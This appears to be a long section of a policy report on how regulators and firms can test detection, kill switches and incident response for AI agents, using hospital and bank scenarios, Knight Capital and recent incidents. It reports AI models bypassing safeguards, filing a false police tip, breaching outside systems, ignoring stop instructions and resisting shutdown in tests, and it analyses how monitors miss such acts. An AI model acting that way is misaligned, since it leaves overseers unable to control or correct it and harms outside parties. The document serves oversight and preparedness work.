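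The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that after the false tip, Anthropic ran its new detection and blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one. That test is a sensible minimum, but developers can tune a tool to known cases without making it better at catching new ones. A supervisor can ask instead for a blind test, in which someone outside the monitoring team slips 20 harmless out-of-scope actions into a test copy of the system over a week and the team reports what it found. Because 20 is a small sample, a monitor that catches 18 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

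### Identity logs and the organisations on the receiving end

The TechRadar executive's main technical objection is that the guidance's four layers leave out identity, meaning the logins, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. The executive co-founded the security company Mitiga and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The guidance does recommend giving agents only the access they need, and it refers to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. But an operator who treated the four layers as a checklist could collect a great deal of data without checking which login placed an order.

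The objection is right for a hospital or a bank, which often can't see inside the model or its harness. Login records may be the best evidence such a firm controls, but they are of little use if nobody knows which logins belong to agents. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), a set of slides by the head of Amazon Web Services' customer incident team, recommends a current inventory of every account and token that an AI system creates, each with a human owner and a tested way to revoke it. An examiner can test the inventory by picking an unfamiliar login from the previous day's log and asking whose it is.

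The executive also says that the guidance neglects victims, but this criticism is too broad. Practice 8 tells developers to notify organisations whose systems their agents compromised, including those that were not the final target. However, this helps only once the developer has noticed the compromise. It doesn't help organisations detect one first, and few seem to do so. Anthropic's models breached three organisations, and neither of the two that the company managed to reach had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

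### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a large bank's agents take one million actions a day, of which 20 are out of scope. The bank uses a monitor that catches 90% of out-of-scope actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On an average day, it catches 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,980. Staff therefore get about 1,018 alarms a day, of which roughly one in 57 is real.

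If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 85 hours of work a day. With six hours of checking in a shift, the bank needs 14 people on duty every day and about 20 on the payroll to cover weekends. They will dismiss 56 false alarms for each real one, and after a few weeks they are likely to start dismissing real ones too.

The table compares ways of improving the monitor. In the last row, a second check looks only at the flagged actions. It forwards 90% of the correctly flagged actions and 5% of the wrongly flagged ones.

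| Monitor | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 85 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 85 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% | 10 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1%, then a second check | 16 | 50 | 24% | 6 |

The workload depends mostly on the number of false alarms and barely on the detection rate. When a vendor advertises that its product catches 99% of bad actions, a supervisor should ask how often it flags good ones. However, the second check misses about two more real cases a day.

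Another approach is to have people review only the alarms about actions that would be hard to undo. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions move money or delete data, and ten of the 20 out-of-scope actions are among them. The original monitor would then raise about 19 alarms on that group, nine of them real, and one person could check them all in a morning. The other 990,000 actions could get a simpler check the next day.

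The figure of 20 in a million is an assumption, but published rates make it reasonable. According to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, or 100 in a million. The rate for unauthorised data transfers was below 0.0002%, or two in a million. These rates count the model's responses rather than a bank agent's actions, and they exclude anything the monitoring missed. At two in a million, the bank's monitor would raise more than 500 false alarms for every real one.

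The calculation also affects what a firm can safely automate. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor for Anthropic's test environments that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In a laboratory, a false alarm means one abandoned test. A bank that copied the design would abandon about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day, including some wage and mortgage payments. It could instead hold each flagged payment for up to an hour while the agent carries on with other work. Most customers wouldn't notice, and a held payment is easier to deal with than one already sent. Where an agent can do serious harm within minutes, such a hold is close to essential.

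One failure can also produce many out-of-scope actions, such as the glove agent's 120 orders. If the monitor had a separate 90% chance of catching each order, it would miss both of the first two in only 1% of such incidents. But repeated orders are nearly identical, so a monitor that accepts the first will probably accept the rest. A simple count of orders per hour would detect this repetition better.

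### How long discovery took in 2026

Published delays often combine the time an operator took to notice an event with the time it then took to tell anyone, and only the first measures detection. OpenAI's 84-day delay in the Australian Medicare case, for example, is counted up to notification.

The false police tip has the best-documented dates. The model submitted it at 11.27 p.m. on 18 July. The police say Anthropic told them it discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified them on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic's report of 9 October agrees with the police on what the model did. A White House statement based on the company's disclosure also puts the discovery in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.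 The 72-day gap therefore looks sound. A footnote in Anthropic's report dates the notification a day later, to 8 October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site. The two sides met on 8 October, which may explain the difference, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

The police spam filter caught the tip, so no detective saw it and nobody had a reason to look for it. Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports that after the October meeting, police found the submission in the website's records and the email still in the spam folder. The filter prevented harm, but it also removed the only chance that a recipient would ask who had sent the tip.

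Other delays were longer. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the three breaches it disclosed in July, which dated from April. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic says its first search, in which an AI agent looked through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The company's search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At a minute each, one person would need more than 900 years to read them, so firms have to search by machine and accept that they will miss some breaches.

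Detection was much faster where somebody was watching. According to Freedom Bunker's dates, AISI's staff caught their agents about three days after the first unauthorised actions. Hugging Face, which has its own security staff, caught the attack on its systems before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

These cases can't establish a typical delay. Events that nobody has discovered are missing from the record, which makes detection look faster than it is. But the laboratories were searching old transcripts in bulk, which turns up old events and can make detection look slower. The cases still show that delays of months happen at companies with far more monitoring expertise than a hospital has.

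TechRadar's executive says firms typically keep logs for 90 days. An operator that discovered an event after 72 days would then have 18 days to save the evidence, and one that took seven months would find the logs already deleted. Saul suggests keeping logs for at least as long as the firm takes, on average, to detect an incident, but that is too short because many incidents take longer than average to detect. Keeping logs for a year would have covered every delay described here.

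### What NIST's workshop found about evidence

In NIST's report on its May workshop, participants similarly warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Much security monitoring looks for signs of a break-in, but a malfunctioning agent that uses its own login leaves none.

Participants therefore wanted firms to record the model's reasoning as well. They also asked for common formats for incident records, ways to trace a task as it passes from one agent to another, and up-to-date lists of models, agents, logins and outside suppliers. A regulator of forty hospitals would benefit most from common formats, because without them it would have to reconcile forty kinds of log by hand.

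Firms have to arrange this beforehand because, as Saul says, evidence that a firm did not collect before an incident does not exist. He recommends a reference card that lists, for each part of the business, the questions an investigator would ask, the log that holds each answer, and the search to run. Amazon sells logging services, but the advice costs little to follow. For the glove agent, one line of the card might read, "What did it order last night? Supplier's order history, filtered by the agent's login."

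Prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information, and MeriTalk reports that participants saw a tension between preserving these records and protecting their contents. A hospital could keep full prompts for 90 days under restricted access and a basic record of each action (time, tool, amount, login) for a year. For older events, it would lose some of the explanation but could still establish what the agent did. NIST plans to look at its guidance on logs but has set no deadline, so a regulator that wants minimum retention periods soon will have to set them itself.

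### Three detection tests

The first test begins with a customer's complaint. Suppose a water company's AI agent is only allowed to explain bills but has started cancelling direct debits. With the chief executive's consent, the organisers have someone ring the ordinary helpline and say, "My direct debit has stopped and I didn't ask for that." The caller doesn't mention AI. Evaluators time how long the complaint takes to reach someone who can read the agent's log, and then how long the company takes to find the other 340 affected customers on the organisers' list. If the call handler restores the direct debit, apologises and closes the case, the company has failed to detect that the agent exceeded its scope, even though the customer is satisfied.

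In a variation, the firm is the injured party, and an AI developer emails to say that one of the developer's models submitted something through the firm's public website 72 days ago. One item on a readiness checklist from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, is whether a firm's plan covers this situation, including whom to call, what to request from the developer and what the firm owes its own customers. The organisers can plant a harmless submission 72 days beforehand and see whether anyone can still find it.

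In the second test, the hospital's harness log shows 40 glove orders and the words "task complete", while the supplier's records show 120 orders. Players have to decide how much money is at risk and what to tell the regulator. The organisers choose the cause of the mismatch beforehand and prepare evidence of it that players can request. The agent might have used a second login whose orders go to a separate log, or deleted entries. A good team works from the supplier's higher figure, saves both sets of records before anyone restarts anything, and tells the regulator that the figures differ. A question from SANS is useful at this point: could the firm prove that nobody tampered with its records, or only say that it found no evidence of tampering?

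In the third test, a software update stops the monitor at 5 p.m. on Friday. The dashboard shows no alarms, just as it would on a quiet evening. At the bank with 1,018 alarms a day, staff should notice within the hour, because they normally see about 42 in that time. At a hospital with one alarm a week, a day without alarms is normal, so staff would have no reason to suspect a failure. The hospital's IT department could send a harmless but forbidden action through the system every hour and have someone paged if no alarm follows. Once players know that the monitor has failed, they have to decide whether the agent may keep working unmonitored until the monitoring vendor's support desk reopens on Monday.

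## Testing kill switches and the authority to use them

Once the hospital has noticed the glove orders, somebody has to stop them. A kill switch stops an agent, or a group of agents, from acting further. A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when a measured quantity passes a set limit, such as 20 orders in an hour. Either can apply to anything from a single order to a whole market, so whoever gives the instruction to "switch it off" has to specify what to stop. The hospital needs to stop enough to end the agent's buying, but stopping more than that may cut off services that were working properly.

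### Six levels of stopping

The times in the table are rough, and assume that someone has prepared the control and decided to use it.

| Level | Who can act | How fast | What else stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A person who approves it, or an automatic limit in the ordering or payment system | Before the action happens | Nothing | The agent, which may try another way |
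| One credential (a login or access token) | The hospital's IT department, or the supplier for its own website | Minutes | Any staff or software sharing the login | Orders already accepted, and work through other logins |
| One agent | The hospital, if it has the control, or the software company that runs the agent | Seconds to minutes | The agent's proper work | Queued payments, copies of the agent, and other agents it has already instructed |
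| All agents on one version | The software company or the model's developer | Minutes to hours | The same agents at other customers | Agents on other versions, and queued actions |
| A provider's whole service | The provider, possibly under a government order | Minutes to hours | Everything customers run on it, faulty or not | Models on firms' own machines, and queued actions |
| A market | The operator of the exchange or payment system, sometimes at a regulator's request | Seconds, if automatic | Everyone's trades or payments, including those people make themselves | Activity elsewhere, and debts already due |

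Stopping single actions does the least collateral damage. The trading platform Capital.com requires two confirmations before an agent can place a trade, according to *Who Can Shut Down a Broker During an AI Attack?* (Chmiel, 2026). At Interactive Brokers, the AI can only draft an instruction, which the client must turn into an order. But approvals take more staff time as volume grows. At the bank whose agents take a million actions a day, spending 30 seconds approving each one would take about 8,300 hours of work a day. Approving only the 10,000 that move money or delete data would take 83 hours, or 14 people. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a June speech to central bankers, that relying on a human check for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic".

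Revoking a login is often the best control a hospital has, because it doesn't need the software company's help. It can be slower than it looks, though, because many login systems give a program a temporary token that keeps working after someone disables the account, often for an hour or so. IT has to cancel the token as well. Suppose the duty manager gets the login disabled at 6.27 p.m., within the exercise's 15 minutes. If the token lasts until 7 p.m., the agent still places its last order at 6.40 and spends the full £60,000.

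Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already started. If it scheduled a payment for midnight, the bank will send it unless someone cancels it there. If it told a second agent to book deliveries, that agent will keep booking them. The hospital's plan therefore needs a list of places to check after the stop, starting with the bank, the supplier and any other agent that takes instructions from the first.

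The hospital can't operate the last three levels itself, so it needs a phone number that the software company answers on a Friday evening and a contract that sets how quickly the company must act. If the same fault appears at forty hospitals, suspending the version is quicker than asking each hospital to revoke a login, but it also stops agents that were working as intended.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

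Trading firms have the longest experience with software that can spend money faster than people can react. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market, but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split a large order into small ones and sent them out until the large one was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares, so the old code would no longer stop once the large order was filled. The new software also reused the setting that had once turned the old code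 on.

From 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9.30. Over about 45 minutes, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions, which produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost over $460 million.

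Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind under the heavy volume. The internal account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began making the same error as the eighth. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

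Knight had already had a warning that cost it less. After a disaster-recovery test one weekend in October 2011, a trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that desk's system and added a check of test data to its checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The case is relevant to anyone who runs a live exercise because the test itself caused the loss and the firm learned too little from it.

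### Rules for trading firms

The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. Their systems must block orders that would exceed a customer's or the firm's preset credit or capital limit, along with apparent duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size. Each broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

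These limits are circuit breakers that act before an order leaves the firm, so they don't depend on a manager's decision. Knight lacked them even though it was subject to the rule. Its staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Its chief executive then certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. A supervisor who collects signed statements about the controls on AI agents may get similar assurances unless somebody tests the controls.

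The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also requires a switch. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or be able at all times to reach someone who does. Each year the firm must test its controls at twice the highest volume of the previous six months, without affecting its live systems.

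In its answer *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, allows firms to use a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single switch, provided that one decision by the firm is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. ESMA also suggests gradual procedures to limit the disorder that a sudden withdrawal could cause in the market.

A firm's own kill switch may fail, so the trading venue has one too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to suspend a member, on their own initiative or at the regulator's request. They must also be able to cancel a member's orders at its request when, for technical reasons, the member cannot cancel them itself.

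### Which lessons apply to AI agents

Neither Knight's $2 million limit nor the hospital's policy against buying was connected to the system that placed the orders. The hospital could ask its supplier to reject anything over £1,000 a day from the agent's login. With that limit in place, the agent would have placed two orders instead of 120, even if nobody had been watching. The hospital could also copy the exchange's backup switch by agreeing with its main suppliers that they will freeze its account on a call from any of three named people. Knight's failed repair is a strong argument for stopping the system before looking for the cause.

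The switch itself is harder to copy. A broker's orders leave in a standard format through a few known connections, where the firm can cancel them. An agent may act through email, supplier websites and databases within a minute. If it has emailed a sales desk to agree a contract, there is no pending order to cancel, and the hospital's lawyers will have to argue that the agent had no authority to make the contract.

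Stopping halfway is also more dangerous for some agents than for others. Cancelling a share order simply removes it, but an agent halted while moving patient records to a new database may leave some in the old system, some in the new one and some in both. Before deploying such an agent, a firm should know which steps it can safely interrupt. Even in trading, stopping orders does not reverse completed trades, and Knight still had to dispose of its unwanted positions after the orders ceased.

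Knight's old code also made the same mistake every time, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another route, as PocketOS's did when its login failed. Specialists disagree about how much this difference matters. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, some members of the panel, drawn from banks, technology firms and universities, asked whether AI raises any risks that ordinary algorithmic trading does not. Members also noted that AI systems are less predictable and operate at a different scale. The cautious assumption for a firm designing a switch is that the agent will not stop just because someone tells it to. The Meta director's agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. The switch should therefore work by removing the agent's access.

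### Who may legally order a stop

A sector regulator should first check the powers it already has. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, for example, UK financial regulators can require a firm to stop an activity, immediately if the matter is urgent. That power covers a bank's payment agent well enough because the agent carries out a regulated activity, although Parliament did not write the power with AI agents in mind.

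Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that buys gloves is not on the list, so Article 14 may never apply to it.

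Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before making such a request, so the power is better suited to a fault that persists for weeks than to one that must be stopped within hours.

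Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code singles out four kinds of catastrophic risk, including people no longer being able to reliably direct or shut down an AI system, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. China's guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services sort incidents into four levels of severity and call on providers to prepare, monitor, act swiftly and then assess their own response.

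In the United States, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so for a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). In August, Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass the bill this year.

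In the UK House of Commons, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, in an emergency. Even if Parliament accepted the amendment, no minister could order a shutdown until the government had made those regulations. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security.

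The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, where the bill was in committee in August. The government's own plans look narrower. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the bill was likely to gain provisions on AI, focused on reporting and disclosing incidents.

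Supporters of these laws reasonably argue that a shutdown order won't work if the developer has no means of carrying it out. Without a legal duty, a developer might not find out whether it can suspend one version of its model until an emergency. Clement-Jones calls the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it reaches critical infrastructure.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises an objection about business continuity, since a shutdown order aimed at one dangerous use of a model would also stop other customers' ordinary work. Closing a data centre is cruder still, because the centre may host thousands of organisations with no connection to the agent. Under the British proposals, a minister could close a data centre in Britain, but that would not stop an agent running in another country. ITPro's *An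 AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the view that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

Others doubt that anybody could turn every AI system off. Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise doubted that every vulnerable machine could be shut down, and anyone can run an openly published model on hardware its developer doesn't control. Models have also sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, which is one reason Semafor expects the American requirement to be tricky to implement. A kill switch is therefore not enough alone, but it is still worth having because the agents that banks and hospitals use mostly run on commercial services that a provider can suspend.

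The more serious limitation for a supervisor of ordinary firms is that both the American and the British proposals are meant for catastrophes. A hospital that overspends by £60,000 will not come near the threshold, and the company that sold it the agent may earn far less than $500 million. The hospital, its software company and its supplier will still hold the practical power to stop that agent.

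### A switch for a whole market

In her June speech, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed how AI agents might amplify a market panic by reacting to the same signal in the same way. She said simulations could explore whether finance needs guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, took the speech as a sign that the Bank sees a need for rules specific to AI, after years of insisting that existing ones were enough. Breeden said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", and she proposed no particular switch.

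Stock markets already have circuit breakers that halt trading for everyone. In the United States, trading in shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The index reached the 7% limit four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time without much difficulty. In January 2016, however, a new circuit breaker in China closed the stock markets early on two of its first four days, and the regulator withdrew it. Many observers thought traders had sold faster to get out before the halt. AI agents that can calculate how close a halt is might do the same.

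In February, some members of the Bank's consortium asked whether a kill switch might disrupt critical functions, such as by shutting off a system but also impeding payments across the financial system. Members also said agents may act too quickly for the usual process of escalating a decision to someone who can use a switch. The minutes record members' views, not the Bank's policy.

That objection is much stronger for payments than for trading. A fund that can't sell shares for 15 minutes may lose money, but it can still carry out most of its plans. If payments stop for an afternoon, wages don't arrive, house purchases fall through, and a solvent firm may miss a debt payment due that day. A market-wide switch for payments would have to stop agents' payments and let the others through. This is possible only if each payment made by an agent is labelled as such, much as European trading firms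 must know which algorithm sent each order. Regulators who want the option later would need to ask for the label now, while payment companies are still designing their systems for agents.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, a member suggested that AI agents that actively drive the behaviour of many customers would need stronger controls, including kill switches. A consortium working group also proposed that firms define in advance their controls for containing each type of failure.

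### Boards and the shutdown decision

Australia's regulators have pressed firms' boards to decide who may use a kill switch before they need it. In June and July 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including banks, insurers, brokers and their suppliers. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) lists questions that participants thought boards should ask, including whether the firm has already made its key decisions on escalation, shutdown, recovery and communications, and whether it has tested them under pressure. A firm should treat any key decision that people would debate for the first time during an incident as a "priority gap".

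The roundtables were mainly about attackers who use AI, although APRA and ASIC also mention unintended actions by increasingly autonomous agents. The difference matters when a board decides who should have the authority to shut systems down. During an attack, the head of security wants to disconnect systems and few colleagues will object. When the firm's own agent misbehaves, the manager who has to stop it may have targets that depend on it. A board could therefore give someone outside that manager's department an equal right to stop the agent.

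Chmiel points out that the paper creates no new rule or deadline, and that the regulators published no figures on how individual firms are doing. The paper is therefore not evidence that Australian boards have made these decisions. A supervisor elsewhere can still use the questions, and should ask to see the minutes recording the board's answer.

### When the authorised person is absent

In this test, the organisers check who can suspend the agent under the hospital's plan, then announce that she is on a flight until 10 p.m. Evaluators time how long it takes someone else to suspend it.

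Stopping an agent takes both permission and access, and different people often hold them. The hospital's head of supplies can give the order but doesn't have the password, and the technician who has it won't act without her approval. If each of them is reachable on 90% of Friday evenings, the hospital can stop the agent on only 81% of those evenings. With two people for each role, the figure rises to 98%. Both results assume that absences are unrelated, so the backups don't help when all four people are away at the same event, such as a Christmas party.

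The exercise may also show that the authority to suspend an agent is held by someone too senior. If a duty manager suspends a purchasing agent that is working properly, the hospital misses a weekend of price comparisons, a small loss compared with the orders a faulty agent might place. She should be able to suspend it without asking, and needs to know that nobody will blame her if the suspension was unnecessary. The hospital can leave the decision to restart to someone more senior.

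An authority should run the same test on itself. At 9 p.m. in the scenario, the organisers ask its duty officer to order a second hospital to suspend its agent, and ask the lawyer on call to draft the order. If the lawyer needs until Monday to find the legal power, the authority has found a delay that testing at the hospital would not have revealed.

### When the switch works only in part

In the second test, the players suspend the agent and the engineer reports that orders are still arriving, at one a minute instead of three. The organisers choose the cause in advance, such as a token that hasn't expired, a second copy of the agent, or another agent carrying out instructions it received earlier. Good players check the supplier's order history, because the agent's own dashboard may wrongly show that everything has stopped. They then ask the supplier to freeze the account, which stops the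 spending while they look for the cause.

A further inject, based on Knight's experience, could have the IT department offer to restore last week's version on every server. If the players agree, they learn ten minutes later that this version has the same fault. If they ask to try it on one server first, the engineer reports the fault before it does any harm.

A drill should then test whether the hospital's real switch works. While a script sends dummy orders to the test copy of the purchasing system, someone presses the switch and evaluators count the orders that still arrive. If the script sends one order every 20 seconds and 12 more arrive, the stop took four minutes. A switch that works when the system is quiet may lag when it is busy, so the evaluators should repeat the drill at twice the hospital's highest volume of the previous six months, the level the EU sets for trading firms.

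### When stopping does more harm than continuing

In most exercises, switching the agent off is always safe, which teaches players to do it without thinking. At least one scenario should include a shutdown that causes harm. Suppose an agent orders medicines for several hundred care homes, and one evening it starts substituting the wrong product in 2% of orders. It is due to send 6,000 orders by midnight, so about 120 will be wrong. Staff at the homes no longer know how to order by hand. If the players stop the agent, every resident who needs a delivery in the morning will go without, including those whose orders were correct.

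The better answer is a narrower stop, in which the players hold only the orders where the product differs from the last delivery and release the rest. If there are 300 such orders and a pharmacist needs four minutes to review each, ten pharmacists could finish in two hours. The players should also ask what this filter would miss. If the agent is also doubling some quantities, checking only product names won't catch those orders.

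Evaluators should record whether anyone asked how long the homes could manage without the agent. The firm ought to have worked this out before it let manual ordering lapse. If the homes can manage for only four hours, and finding ten pharmacists on a Friday night takes five, the firm cannot safely stop its agent, even if it has installed a kill switch.

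## Testing response, reporting and recovery

By 7 p.m. on Friday the hospital's agent has stopped buying gloves. The hospital still has to decide how serious the event is, check that nothing the agent started is still running, and save the evidence. It must also tell the supplier, report to any authority with a right to know, find the cause, and choose when to switch the agent back on. According to the National Law Review commentary, Practices 5 to 10 of the October 2026 US guidance cover most of these steps, but the agencies wrote them for laboratories that can inspect their own models. A hospital that rents its agent can do only some of the steps itself, so the exercise largely tests whether it can get other companies to do the rest.

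### Classifying the event

Someone has to rate an event's severity before anyone knows its cause. The guidance recommends that organisations prepare a severity score, and a good one uses facts available in the first half hour: how much money or how many people are involved, whether the event is still going on, whether it affects outsiders, and whether the records agree. The glove purchase cost £60,000, involved one supplier and has stopped, so the finance director can handle it and ring the regulator on Monday. If the agent's log shows 40 orders and the supplier's shows 120, the event should move up a level even though the sum is the same, because the hospital can no longer trust its information about what happened.

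*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' published safety frameworks. The report recommends that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. It recommends that governments agree on a definition of these incidents and criteria for detecting them, consider mandatory reporting, and give developers' employees protected ways to raise concerns. It also calls for developers, AI safety institutes and government departments to coordinate better across sectors and borders.

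A sector regulator can set the missing thresholds for its own firms on one page. For example, it could require its duty officer to wake the chief executive if two hospitals report the same fault within 24 hours, and to call the national cyber agency if any agent has entered a system outside the firm that runs it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme for much larger events, in which regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible. If it is impossible, no response plan will help, and governments can only invest beforehand in systems that an AI could not take over. The paper divides the extremely costly cases into accidental cases, such as many agents interacting faster than people can oversee them, and adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers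 that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Adversarial cases call for escalating measures that someone authorises deliberately and keeps in place until checks confirm that the threat has gone.

He sorts his measures into three classes of severity. For accidental cases, class 0 covers automatic kill switches and human checkpoints inside an organisation. Class 1 includes emergency shutdowns by regulators and splitting national networks, and class 2 means shutdowns across several countries. In the most severe adversarial cases, a government cuts power and accepts catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse.

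The glove order would barely reach class 0. The scheme also depends on knowing whether the system meant to resist, which responders rarely know on the first evening. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification largely outside his framework. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had the same difficulty, because their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. A supervisor can still draw on both halves of the scheme by using the automatic controls first, whatever the cause, and keeping them in place until someone has checked that the threat has gone.

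### Containing an agent that works in eleven places

When malware infects a computer, responders can often unplug it. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough for an agent that can reach many tools and connected services. Suppose the hospital's agent has logins for nine suppliers, a mailbox and the stock system. If IT revokes them one at a time and each takes ten minutes, the last login stays open for nearly two hours.

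Practice 6 recommends shutting down the affected runs automatically, pausing similar agents, revoking the credentials and rebuilding any system the agent compromised. Operators should also remove whatever would let the activity resume, such as hidden code or a secret communication channel. The glove agent might have left something more ordinary, like a monthly repeat order or a rule that forwards the supplier's emails to another address.

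The guidance tells a laboratory to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", and the TechRadar executive points out that every other organisation has to revoke its own. He also recommends that they search for what the agent left behind, including newly authorised apps, published software packages and notes for other agents.

Saul advises firms to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking a live service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. An organiser can test this quickly by asking the IT department to list from memory everywhere the agent can log in, then comparing that list with the software company's.

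### Saving evidence that nobody can recreate

Engineers normally investigate a fault by reproducing it. An agent may respond differently each time, so a fault may still be present even if it doesn't reappear. If an agent exceeds its scope in one of every 50 runs of a task, 20 repeat runs will miss the fault about two thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). An investigator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The records from Friday evening may therefore be the only good evidence investigators ever have.

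Practice 5 lists what to keep: the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), saved versions from training, the environment in which the agent ran, and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The list also includes actions that a control rejected, because these show what the agent was trying to do. The hospital has no access to the weights, but it can ask the software company to keep the same model version, instructions and settings available. It should ask that evening, since the company may be about to replace the model.

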